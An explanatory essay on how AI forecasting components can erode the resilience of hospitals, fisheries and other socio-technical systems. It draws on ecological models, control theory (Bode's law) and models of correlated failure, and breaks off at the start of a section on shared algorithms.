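# Resilience of socio-technical systems that contain AI components

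## What resilience, thresholds and a safe operating space mean

Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, keep performing its function and recover. Consider a hospital emergency department that forecasts tomorrow's arrivals with a learned model and uses the forecast to set its staff rota, which makes it a socio-technical system with an AI component. If the forecasts are good, managers can roster fewer spare nurses and keep fewer empty beds, and on ordinary days the department treats the same patients for less money. But the forecast doesn't help on the day a coach overturns on the motorway, and the department then has to manage with fewer spare nurses and empty beds.

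A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations and machines that work together to produce a result. *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Vert and Sharpanskykh, 2026) lists nuclear plants, railways, distribution networks and hospitals among its examples. An AI component is a learned model or AI agent that predicts, advises or acts within such a system. A hospital's spare nurses and empty beds are slack, meaning capacity that goes unused in normal times and can meet a surge in demand.

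An AI component can be resilient while the system that contains it becomes less so. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, take their technical definition from the US standards institute NIST, under which a resilient information system prepares for disruption, keeps its essential operations going (in a degraded state if need be) and returns to full operation in time. The hospital's forecasting model could meet this definition, restarting within seconds of a server failure, while the hospital became less able to handle the coach crash. Eigner and colleagues also warn against treating AI as an isolated artefact.

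### Return speed, shock size and the capacity to stretch

Vert and Sharpanskykh examined 88 review papers and found 484 conceptualisations of resilience for socio-technical systems. They conclude that most of these are complementary wordings of similar ideas. That seems right for much of the vocabulary, but some of them differ in substance, because a system can be very resilient in one sense and barely resilient in another.

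Engineers often use "resilience" to mean how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. For the hospital, this would be the number of hours until waiting times return to normal after a busy Monday. Brown and Williams (2015), in *Resilience and Resource Management*, call this engineering resilience and note that it usually assumes a single stable state. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, object that the measure is valid only close to the equilibrium, where a system behaves almost linearly. A stable linear system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance of any size, so a measure based on linear behaviour cannot account for collapse.

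The ecologist C. S. Holling had already separated the two ideas in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973). He used "stability" for a fast return to equilibrium with little fluctuation, and "resilience" for how much change a system can absorb while the relationships within it persist. His Lake Michigan example shows why he wanted a second word. From 1898 to 1940, the lake trout catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It then rose noticeably for four years before the stock collapsed, almost to extinction by the 1950s. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were still very few lampreys, but the commercial harvest was probably already at the most the stock could sustain, so a few extra deaths may have been enough to cause the collapse.

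Holling argues that fishing had worn down the stock's resilience over decades with no obvious sign of trouble, and that without the lamprey some other surprise would have caused the collapse. The second claim is an inference. There is no unfished Lake Michigan for comparison, other species and the water were changing too, and Holling concedes that catch statistics exaggerate how step-like such declines are. Still, the case makes the distinction clear, because forty years of fairly steady catches gave no measure of how large a shock the stock could take.

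The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, is the opposite case. Six outbreaks since the early 1700s had killed the mature balsam fir over large areas, and between outbreaks the insect was very rare. But the outbreaks also kept the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the forest and the insect persisted together. Holling calls the budworm forest highly unstable and, because of that, enormously resilient.

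Both meanings concern systems that more or less stay what they are. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people handle surprises in hospitals and aviation, is more interested in systems that change how they work. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorts the uses of the word into four concepts:

- rebound from trauma and return to equilibrium
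- robustness
- graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, when a surprise challenges the system's boundaries
- network architectures that can sustain the ability to adapt as conditions evolve

Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to keep working beyond the limits of its normal performance. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes every system as having an envelope within which it performs, because its resources are finite. At the edge of that envelope, a brittle system's performance falls off abruptly, while an extensible system brings in new resources, relationships and priorities and carries on in a different mode, as emergency departments do after a mass-casualty event. In the coach crash, nurses might come in from home, wards might discharge patients early and a day clinic might become a treatment room. The quantity to watch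 is saturation, which is how much of the system's room for manoeuvre current events have already used up and whether the remainder covers what is coming.

Adaptive capacity is the stock of skills, routines and resources with which people and organisations meet situations nobody planned for. Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that it concerns future action, so it should not be mistaken for a property that a system either has or lacks. Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, likewise defines a resilient system by its ability to adjust before, during and after a disturbance. Graceful degradation is a more modest aim, which is to lose function gradually and safely, instead of all at once, when limits are exceeded. An emergency department that closes to minor injuries but keeps treating heart attacks has degraded gracefully. If it also finds a way to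 treat forty crash victims, it has used its adaptive capacity to extend what it can do.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under a known, specified range of disturbances. A robust system may barely change when disturbed, so its speed of recovery hardly matters. Robustness also doesn't determine how large a shock the system can take. The trout fishery coped with ordinary fluctuations for forty years, but nobody had planned for the lamprey. Extensibility concerns disturbances outside the specified range. If the hospital has tested its generator for an eight-hour power cut, it is robust to eight hours, but what the staff can do in the ninth hour depends on adaptive capacity. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* draws the same contrast in military terms, with robust systems continuing to function as intended and extensible ones stretching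 to support new needs.

### A harvested stock, with numbers

A very small model can show how the size of shock a system can absorb and the speed at which it recovers both shrink while its output improves. The model is only an illustration, with units chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and is not fitted to Lake Michigan or any hospital.

Let x be the size of a renewable stock, say fish, as a fraction of the most the lake can hold. Left alone, the stock grows at the rate x(1 − x). Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, slow again when the lake is nearly full, and fastest at half. People take out a constant amount h per unit of time:

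dx/dt = x(1 − x) − h

The stock holds steady where growth equals harvest, which happens at two levels:

x = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4h))

The upper level is stable. If the stock falls a little below it, growth exceeds the harvest and the stock recovers. The lower level is a tipping level. Below it, growth is less than the harvest, so the stock shrinks, which reduces growth further, until no stock is left.

| Harvest h | Stable level | Tipping level | Tolerable shock (gap between the levels) | Recovery rate |
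|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery rate is the rate at which a small displacement from the stable level dies away. At 0.6 a displacement shrinks to about a third of its size in 1.7 units of time; at 0.2 the same shrinkage takes 5 units. (This is why slowing recovery is a candidate warning sign.)

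Raising the harvest from 0.16 to 0.24 increases output by half, but the tolerable shock and the recovery rate both fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Anyone who watches only the catch sees steady improvement. If a disease then cuts the stock by 0.3 overnight, the outcome depends on the harvest. At h = 0.16 the stock drops from 0.8 to 0.5, where growth is 0.25, and it recovers easily. At h = 0.21 it drops to 0.4, where growth is 0.24, and it recovers slowly. At h = 0.24 it drops to 0.3, where growth is only 0.21, less than the harvest, and it never recovers. Each successive loss of 0.2 in the tolerable shock also allows a smaller increase in harvest: 0.05, then 0.03, then 0.01.

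A threshold is the point past which a system moves to a different state instead of returning. The model has two thresholds. One is the tipping level of the stock. The other is a harvest of 0.25, where the tipping level meets the stable level and no stable stock remains.

Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a collapse does not undo it. Suppose the harvest creeps up to 0.26 and the stock falls to 0.2 before anyone reacts. Returning the harvest to 0.24 doesn't help, because at that harvest any stock below 0.4 keeps falling. A harvest of 0.16 holds the stock at 0.2, and only a smaller one lets it grow. Once the fish are gone, even a complete ban does nothing. Ludwig and colleagues find similar hysteresis in a budworm model, where an outbreak starts when the foliage passes one level and ends only after it has fallen to a much lower one. In a field example, trapping reduced the perch in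 Windermere, an English lake, and Holling reported in 1973 that they showed no tendency to return, although none had been removed from the lake's North Basin since 1947. Hysteresis is not universal, since lakes that received sewage for a time gradually improved after towns diverted it.

Tolerable shock and recovery rate are the same number in every row, √(1 − 4h), because of the equation's simple form. The budworm forest shows that steadiness and persistence do not always go together. The model's tipping level also depends on the fixed quota. If people take 40 per cent of whatever stock there is, the lake still settles at 0.6 and yields 0.24, but the tipping level disappears and the recovery rate is 0.6 instead of 0.2. The catch then varies with the stock. The danger in the third row therefore comes more from taking a constant 0.24 whatever the state of the lake than from the amount itself.

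### The safe operating space

Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced the phrase "safe operating space" in its present sense in their 2009 work on planetary boundaries. They proposed limits for global stressors and argued for keeping some distance from them, because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. More generally, a safe operating space is the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold.

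The fishery example shows why the definition should include the margin. The threshold is a harvest of 0.25. But if the stock has to survive sudden losses of up to 0.3, the gap between the two levels must exceed 0.3, so the harvest must stay below 0.2275. People have to judge how large a loss to prepare for, because the equation doesn't determine it.

Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems*, applied the idea to single lakes, reefs and forests, and added that the safe level of one stressor often depends on the level of another. Warming and nutrient pollution both push lakes towards dominance by toxic cyanobacteria, and data from lakes in several climate zones suggest that cutting nutrient concentrations by a third can offset the effect of one degree of warming. Lake managers cannot stop the warming, but they can reduce the nutrients.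 Similarly, if a change in the water slows the growth of the fishery's stock by 10 per cent, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.225, and a harvest of 0.24 that had been sustainable for years now exceeds it. The number of spare beds the hospital can safely give up also depends on staff sickness, whether the neighbouring hospital is open, and how wrong the forecast can be.

### Coupling

So far the stock has been a single quantity. Hospitals and power grids have many parts, and it matters how those parts are joined. Coupling means how strongly and how quickly a change in one part affects the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to his account of accidents, which he developed after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that complexity and tight coupling together make a major accident almost inevitable in the long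 run.

In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the steps have one fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Any buffers have to be designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or use whatever substitute is available. Perrow calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. The opposite is a linear system, which has separate subsystems, few feedback loops and direct information about what is going on. Complexity and tight coupling are dangerous together because operators need time to work out what is happening, and tight coupling takes that time away.

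The emergency department could move along both of Perrow's dimensions without anybody intending it. If a head nurse reads the forecast in the morning and writes the rota, an experienced person has a few hours to catch a strange number before it affects the ward. If the forecast feeds the rota directly, and the rota feeds the agency bookings and the operating schedule, a wrong number at six o'clock can leave the hospital short of an anaesthetist at eight. A cascade is a failure that spreads in this way from one part to others that depend on it. A common-cause failure looks similar from outside, but the parts fail together because they share a model, supplier, input or rule. Five hospitals that buy the same forecasting model can all be short of staff on the same night even though none of them affected the others.

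Perrow also argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. He points to Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The rival high-reliability theory is more optimistic. Perrow's theory is hard to test because "almost inevitable" doesn't specify a rate, so a decade without accidents would not refute it. The theory is better at describing where to look for trouble than at forecasting accidents.

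Loosening the connections between parts of a system can make it more resilient, but removing them entirely can prevent recovery. Ludwig and colleagues imagine a raft built of loosely joined sections, so that a wave can flip one section and leave the rest afloat, whereas stiff bindings would make the whole raft brittle. Holling cites an experiment with predatory mites and their prey in which population swings grew when movement through the enclosure was unimpeded. Barriers that slowed movement let predator and prey persist, because mites from surviving patches could still recolonise those where the population had died out. Similarly, a hospital with no link to its neighbours is safe from their failures but cannot send them patients.

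### From lakes to organisations

Most of the theory above comes from ecology, and not all of it applies to socio-technical systems. Brown and Williams found that studies of social systems mostly use "resilience" as a metaphor, and that mathematical models of abrupt change in societies are largely missing. By contrast, they found that ecologists have identified and measured the driving variables in many of their cases, sometimes after decades of work. A claim that a hospital is "near its tipping point" therefore usually has much less support than the same claim about a shallow lake.

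Organisations also contain people who see trouble coming and act, just as the occupants of Ludwig's raft can shift their weight before it tips. The boundary of an organisation's safe operating space is therefore harder to find than that of a fish stock, because it moves with what people learn and who is on shift. Woods adds that those in charge tend to be overconfident about where it lies. Staff quietly fill the gaps, so the system looks sturdier than its design, and a manager who sees no failures may cut the resources staff were using to fill them.

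People also partly choose the boundary. A fish stock that has fallen to zero has collapsed by any standard, but an emergency department might be said to have collapsed when the average wait passes four hours, when ambulances queue outside, or when a patient dies in the corridor. Ludwig and colleagues note that someone who does not mind the raft turning over has no loss of stability to worry about. People therefore have to decide what is to persist and which disturbances count before they can measure resilience. The persistent state need not be a good one. In the arid rangelands of the western United States, once mesquite and other woody plants had replaced grass, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. That shrubland is highly resilient by Holling's definition, although ranchers would like it to be less resilient.

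The remaining choice is for whom the system should be resilient. When a hospital fills up, each ward has good reason to protect its last free beds. This preserves the ward's capacity to absorb a shock, but the patients it does not admit have to wait in the emergency department, which then has less room for the next ambulance. Woods describes this kind of behaviour as "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive".

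## Mathematical models of steadier control and hidden fragility

Managers like steady output because they can plan around it. A hospital whose admissions barely vary can write its rota weeks ahead, and a fishing port with a steady catch can count on its income. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, warned that pursuing steady output can damage the system that produces it. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation, because a resource's resilience depends on them.

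Scholars had stated this theory informally and inconsistently, so Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, pieced it together from Holling and Meffe and from works by James Scott and James Acheson. The part about resilience describes how managers treat a complicated system as well-bounded and roughly linear, and choose one or a few outputs to maximise. They then apply extensive control, often with new machinery, to make the real system behave like their simplified version. This suppresses whatever the simplified version left out, and the system becomes more vulnerable to disturbance. When it starts to deteriorate, managers treat the symptoms with more control. Cox adds that some of this control is unavoidable and may even be desirable.

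Managers who steady a catch often raise it too, so a later collapse could come from the steadiness or from taking more fish. A verbal theory leaves these two causes tangled, but in a mathematical model one can change the variation and hold everything else constant.

### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used three well-understood models, each with more than one stable state. They compared runs in which a manager reduced short-term variance (variation over a few years) with runs in which nobody did.

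They tracked the effect with a variance spectrum, which gives the variance of a fluctuating record at each frequency, from slow swings to fast ones. In yearly data, the fastest visible swing is up one year and down the next. White noise has the same variance at every frequency, while red noise, like many ecological records, has most of its variance in the slow swings.

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus flows in, builds up in the sediment and can return to the water, where it feeds algae. The lake stays clear below a load of 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, which is the safe operating space for clean water. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between sediment and water. Above 1.84, the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. A simulated sewage plant operator smooths water quality by briefly releasing slightly more or less phosphorus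 to counter the effects of recent shocks. This smoothing reduced variance for swings with periods shorter than about six years but increased it for slower ones. It also caused the lake to leave its clear state at a lower load.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated two kinds of fishery manager. One smooths the environmental shocks themselves, which is rarely possible outside a model but leaves the harvest rule unchanged. The other adjusts the catch each year to keep it even, as a real fishery might. In both cases the short-term variance of the catch fell, the long-term variance rose, and the population collapsed at a lower harvest rate. Evening out the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so that version mixes two causes of collapse. In the smoothed-shock version and the lake model, the change in variation is the only cause, so they are better evidence that it does harm by itself.

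The rangeland is a dry savanna that can switch irreversibly from grass to woodland if overgrazing coincides with drought. The manager steadies the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants. Without this management, grass declined smoothly as ranchers added cattle, but with it the grass collapsed to nothing at a lower stocking density and woody plants took over.

The slow swings cause the damage because the effects of bad years accumulate. A fish stock that recovers easily from one bad year may not survive four in a row. Suppose that each year is good or bad with equal probability. If the years are independent, the chance that four given consecutive years are all bad is 1 in 16. Now suppose that each year has an 80 per cent chance of being the same as the one before. Conditions change less often, which looks like greater stability, but the chance that those four years are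 all bad rises to about 1 in 4. The variance of any single year is the same in both cases.

The effect of control also depends on which variation the manager removes. Carpenter and colleagues ran a version of the rangeland model in which management reduced the slow swings and accepted larger fast ones, so that the spectrum became whiter. Grass stayed abundant across the whole range of stocking levels. Control can therefore add resilience, but in this case it made years less predictable, and Carpenter and colleagues doubt that managers or the public would willingly accept that.

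They list six effects of controlling variance, and the support for them is uneven:

| Effect | Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance moves from fast swings to slow ones | Long cycles may cross a threshold | The three models |
| The safe operating space changes | Collapse comes at a lower load, harvest or stocking level | The three models |
| Managers observe fewer conditions | They lose chances to learn how the system behaves | Argument from adaptive management |
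| Variance stops working as an indicator | Managers miss a decline in resilience | Earlier work on warning signals |
| Adaptive systems lock in | They respond poorly to gradual change | Cases from irrigated farming |
| Exposure to moderate stress falls | Novel shocks do more harm | Earlier work in ecology and, by analogy, human health |

Irrigation farmers in Australia's Goulburn–Broken catchment concentrated on high-value crops and became good at handling the market and climate fluctuations that affect those crops. The standardised system made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. In Nepal, the Pumpa irrigation system became well adapted to particular fluctuations in weather and water, but vulnerable to longer-term changes in climate and in the institutions that manage the water.

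The loss of information probably matters most for AI components, although none of the three models contains one. A forecasting model learns from the records of the system it serves. If its forecasts help keep that system steady, later records will contain fewer extreme days, and the next version of the model will have less data about what happens on such days.

### The waterbed effect

Hendrik Bode derived an exact law for feedback systems that works like a waterbed, where pressing down on one part makes another rise. Stein (2003) explains the law in *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture.

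A feedback controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes back. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, let |S(ω)| be the size of the deviation with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. A value of 0.5 means the controller halves the deviation, and a value of 2 means it doubles it. Doubling can happen because every real controller acts a little late, and a push that arrives half a cycle late adds to the swing it should have opposed.

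Bode's law is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Chen's *Principles of feedback design* gives the conditions. The system must be linear, with one input and one output, and stable both with and without the controller. The combined response of system and controller must fade at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω².

Halving disturbances over a band of frequencies of width 1 contributes ln 0.5, or about −0.69, to the integral. The controller has to offset this by amplifying disturbances at other frequencies, for example by doubling them over another band of width 1. If the second band is only a quarter as wide, the logarithm there has to be four times as large, so disturbances grow sixteenfold.

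Stein argues that the increases, like the reductions, have to fit below a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above it, engineers don't know exactly how their equipment behaves. Mathematically, the same total increase could be spread over a band of width 10, where it would be only 7 per cent at each frequency, or over a band of any greater width. But this would require the system to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies, and no physical system does.

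The trade is worse if the system is unstable without its controller, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. The right-hand side of the equation is then a positive number, which grows with the speed at which the system runs away. For a stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top, that speed is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the available bandwidth is Ω, the best a controller can do across the whole band is

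|S| = exp(π√(g/ℓ) / Ω)

Stein estimates a person's bandwidth at roughly 2 hertz, or between 10 and 15 radians per second. With Ω at 12.6 radians per second, the formula gives a factor of 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 3.2 for a 45-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At a factor of 12, the smallest slip drops the stick, which is why nobody can balance a pencil for long.

A faster controller has a larger Ω and can balance shorter sticks. This is useful, but it also lets people operate systems that no human could take over by hand if the controller failed. Stein calls such controllers operationally critical. One example is the controller in the Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft. The aircraft's prototype crashed on landing in 1989, partly because of its control system.

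Forecasts can ease the trade-off, because Bode's law applies only to controllers that react to a deviation after it has begun. If a hospital knows from the fixture list that the stadium will draw a large crowd on Saturday, it can bring in extra nurses before any queue forms. If the surge is d and the hospital prepares for f, feedback only has to deal with the remainder, d − f. A perfect forecast would leave no remainder at any frequency, which Bode's law allows.

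The forecast must use information from outside the feedback loop. A linear rule that predicts next week's queue from last week's queues is part of the feedback controller, so the law applies to it in full. A wrong forecast can also be worse than none. If the hospital predicts a regular wave of patients at the right size but half a cycle late, it has the fewest staff when it needs the most, and the mismatch between staff and patients is twice what it would be without a forecast. If nobody predicted a coach crash, f is zero, and the hospital can rely only on its reactions and any remaining slack.

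The law can indicate where problems may arise in a learned, nonlinear controller, but it gives no exact bound. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles the deviation at the same frequency, so a single curve S describes every case. A nonlinear system has no such curve because it may barely respond to small disturbances and overreact to large ones, or turn a fast disturbance into a slow swing. Retraining the model changes its behaviour again. Engineers can apply the law approximately to small disturbances around one operating point if the controller responds smoothly there, but collapse happens far from that point. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no theory as complete as Bode's exists for nonlinear ecosystems, and their evidence for a similar trade-off there comes from the simulations.

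### Designs tuned to the expected hazard

The waterbed effect concerns the timing of disturbances, but a system can also become fragile because its designers arrange its protection around the hazards they expect. Carlson and Doyle study this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark that hits a tree burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after the fire, averaged over all the places where a spark could land.

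If trees stand at random, planting more increases the yield only up to a critical density. Above that density, most trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. A designer can do much better by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle assume that sparks are common in some parts of the grid and rare in others, and that the designer knows the pattern. They then choose the layout that maximises yield. In one version, they add trees one at a time, each at the site that most improves the expected yield. This produces a dense forest divided into compact cells, with a yield above 0.9.

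The optimisation puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In an invented example, a forest has 50 hectares in the west and 50 in the east, and nine sparks in ten land in the west. There are enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight blocks, and a fire burns the whole block in which it starts. The best layout has six blocks in the west and two in the east, while an even layout would have four on each side.

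| Where sparks land | Average loss, tuned layout | Average loss, even layout |
|---|---|---|
| 90% west, as planned | 10 ha | 12.5 ha |
| Half and half | 16.7 ha | 12.5 ha |
| 90% east | 23.3 ha | 12.5 ha |

While the forecast holds, the tuned layout loses 2.5 fewer hectares per fire than the layout that ignored it, but if the pattern reverses, it loses almost 11 more. In Carlson and Doyle's own model, when sparks are spread evenly over a layout tuned to a concentrated pattern, large fires are more likely than small ones. A design flaw can do similar harm, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. A randomly planted forest performs worse on average but does not have this weakness, since moving a few trees makes no difference to its fires.

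Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimised tolerance" for this combination of high yield and robustness to the hazards a design anticipates with extreme sensitivity to flaws and unanticipated hazards. Engineers can protect against further hazards, such as several sparks at once, by accepting a lower yield. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not meant to represent any particular system and has little to do with managing real forests. They also observed, but did not measure, a similar pattern in computer networks, which cope with the loss of a router but are very sensitive to software bugs.

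In the emergency department, the forecast of arrivals corresponds to the model's spark pattern, and spare nurses correspond to its firebreaks. A better forecast reduces expected harm in the model, and probably in the hospital too. But the higher the forecast's confidence that demand will fall on Monday mornings, the stronger the case for moving the last spare nurse off Thursday night, which would leave that shift with no spare staff for an unexpected surge.

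### Good information and wrong information

In the models so far, the person in charge knows everything about the system except where the next spark will land. In *Knowledge infrastructure and safe operating spaces in social–ecological systems*, Anderies, Mathias and Janssen (2019) studied how the safe operating space depends on the way a society gathers knowledge and regulates. Using a standard model of a harvested resource, they found a small safe operating space that exists whatever type of policy the regulator uses, and a larger one that exists only if the regulator applies the right policy.

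The same three researchers examined what happens when the knowledge is wrong in Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2018), *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space*. In their fishery, people fish more when it pays and less when it doesn't. The regulator can change only a fee, so fishing responds with a delay. A starting point counts as safe if the fishery has a better than 90 per cent chance of staying alive and profitable for 100 time steps. They compared five regulators:

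- one who charges the same licence fee every year
- one whose tax depends on the amount of fishing
- one who raises the fee when the stock becomes more variable
- one who steers the stock towards the level with the greatest sustainable yield
- one who knows everything about the system and computes the best fee at every moment

With correct information, the all-knowing regulator had the largest safe operating space. Some of its decisions look reckless, such as lowering the tax when there are few fish and little fishing, but it does this to reduce the size of later swings. The obvious cautious policy, setting the highest tax from the start, can do worse because of the delay, and may let the stock fall dangerously low. This is the best argument in these models for sophisticated control, and so for capable AI components, because a controller that represents the dynamics correctly can find safe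 paths that a simple rule would miss.

But the result depends on correct information. When the all-knowing regulator overestimated how many fish the water could support, its safe operating space could vanish, and the fishery crossed a tipping point while the regulator believed it was safe. When the error in the fish count was large enough, the regulator with the fixed fee did better than the sophisticated one, because a fixed fee doesn't depend on the count.

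Some errors made little difference or even helped. The regulator that watched for rising variance became safer when its counts were too high, because inflated counts also inflate the variance, and the resulting false alarms made it more careful. Misjudging how often extreme events occur made little difference to the all-knowing regulator. Mathias and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best under every kind of error and recommend using several. That advice is sound for their fishery, but the exact ranking of the five strategies depends on the size of error they chose, around 50 per cent.

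Even accurate control can lead to fragility if people use up the safety margin it provides. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Freeman, Anderies and colleagues, 2019) models hunter-gatherers who move between two habitats that are productive in opposite seasons. Moving gives each person a steadier supply of food and lets the land support more people. But as the population grows towards the new maximum, the system tolerates shocks less well, and a failure in one habitat can spread to the other as people move. The same steadiness would have been harmless with a smaller population. Managers do something similar when they respond to a good forecast by cutting spare staff.

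### How much variation to allow

Safety engineers can object that this is dangerous advice. Much accident prevention works by reducing variation, such as in the dose of a drug, the pressure in a vessel or the way a crew carries out a checklist. An organisation that learns to tolerate deviations may also tolerate one that starts an accident.

Variation is welcome only inside known limits. Carpenter and colleagues define the safe operating space by its thresholds and place no condition on how the system moves within them. They object to correcting every small movement well inside the limits, but they accept a hard limit on phosphorus and, by extension, on pressure. They also do not suggest that shocks are good in general. Preventing sparks would reduce losses in the forest model, and nothing in the lake or fishery models counts against removing a hazard outright. The harm in those two models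 came from making shocks smaller in the short run, which made them last longer.

This settles the dispute where people know the limits, as they often do for a tested pressure vessel, but not for a hospital or a market, where nobody has measured them. Watching a system run smoothly is a poor substitute for measuring its limits. Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, built a model in which species disappear long after people destroy their habitat, and the benefits people draw from nature decline with them. The simulated system could look stable for a long time after passing its tipping point, and could even seem to recover from a disturbance before it collapsed. They conclude that recent stability is not a reliable guide to the safe operating space.

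The safety engineers are also right about systems that are unstable without control. Stein points out that even a working controller keeps such systems stable only near their operating point, so a large enough swing takes them beyond recovery. The permissible variation therefore depends on the distance to that limit, which shrank in the fish harvest example as the catch grew. Where the limit is uncertain, it is sensible to build up slack before relaxing the control.

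### What models without AI can show about AI

None of the simulated managers is an AI component. Carpenter and colleagues' managers follow a fixed smoothing rule and do not learn, while Mathias and colleagues' best-informed regulator has complete knowledge from the start. A learned controller could resemble either, depending on its training. Rewarding it for keeping bed occupancy even from one week to the next may produce something like the smoothing rule. It should behave more like the regulator if it is rewarded for avoiding collapse over many years, and it will then need accurate knowledge of conditions that its training data rarely contain.

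Reducing short-term variance brought collapse closer in three modelled systems, which is enough to refute the general claim that a steadier system must be safer. But the result depends on the models' assumptions, and one of them may not hold for other systems. Carpenter and colleagues chose ecosystems that have alternative stable states, so collapse was possible from the start. Nobody has shown that an emergency department has a second stable state. If its queues grow in a busy month and shrink again afterwards, slow swings will still hurt patients, but there is no threshold beyond which the department would collapse.

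Researchers cannot estimate from the models how large the effect would be in a hospital or a power grid. They would need records from before and after the AI component was introduced, covering enough time to separate slow swings from fast ones. A six-month pilot, for example, would be too short to reveal a three-year swing, even if it showed that daily variation had fallen.

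## Network models of shared AI and spreading failure

The models so far have one manager looking after one system. Now suppose a region has three hospitals, and each chooses its own forecasting model. In any year, each hospital has a 0.01 probability that its forecast fails and leaves it badly short of staff. If this happens to one hospital, it can send patients to the other two, but if it happens to all three at once, the patients have nowhere to go.

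Suppose three hospitals each use an AI model that has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three happen in the same year with probability 0.01³, or once in a million years. If the hospitals use one model that fails as a unit, all three fail once in a hundred years. In an intermediate case, a tenth of each hospital's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty data feed. All three then fail together about once in a thousand years, almost always from the shared cause, because three separate failures coincide less than once in a million years.

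| | Expected hospital failures per year | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.03 | 1 year in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 0.03 | about 1 year in 1,000 |
| One model that fails as a unit | 0.03 | 1 year in 100 |

Each hospital fails once in a hundred years in every row, so a hospital cannot work out from its own record which row it is in. When failures are nine-tenths independent, joint failure is a thousand times as likely as when they are fully independent. Adding a fourth hospital would make total failure a hundred times rarer in the first row but would barely change it in the other two.

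### Banks that diversify alike

Organisations can end up in the bottom row because each does what is safest for itself. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed this in 2011 with a model of banks that divide their money among the same risky assets. A bank fails if its losses exceed a fixed limit. The banks do not lend to one another, so one failure cannot cause another. Each bank minimises its own risk by spreading its money evenly over all the assets, but then all the banks hold the same portfolio and fail in the same years. Beale and colleagues assume that the cost to society rises faster than the number of failed banks, because an economy can absorb one failure more easily than many at once. If the cost rises steeply enough, society is better off when banks hold different portfolios, even though each bank then fails more often.

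An invented example with two banks and two assets shows the trade-off. Each year, each asset independently has a 9 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of its value and a 1 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. A bank fails if it loses more than 10 per cent.

| | Each bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Each bank holds half of each asset | 2.8% | 2.8% |

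Splitting the money protects a bank from one moderate loss, but not from a severe one. It cuts each bank's risk of failing by almost three-quarters but nearly triples the risk that both fail. Society still gains unless the failure of both banks costs more than ten times as much as the failure of one.

The rare severe loss creates the conflict. If every loss were moderate, with a 10 per cent chance for each asset, two diversified banks would fail together in 1 per cent of years, as often as two specialised banks would, and neither diversified bank would ever fail alone. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with continuous distributions of losses. Full diversification is best for any system of more than four banks if the distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme losses are very rare, while fatter tails favour differences between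 banks.

Real banks may also diversify in a way that raises systemic risk. *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014) analyses 64,289 balance sheets of US commercial banks from 1976 to 2008. The banks' diversification across ten loan sectors averaged 0.51 on the paper's index, against 0.33 for random allocation. In the paper's model, the higher value means more systemic risk. Insurers have a similar problem if they share risk models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites a stress test in which the default of one large US reinsurer did very limited damage, but warns that similar portfolios could make a sell-off considerably worse.

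### One algorithm for every employer

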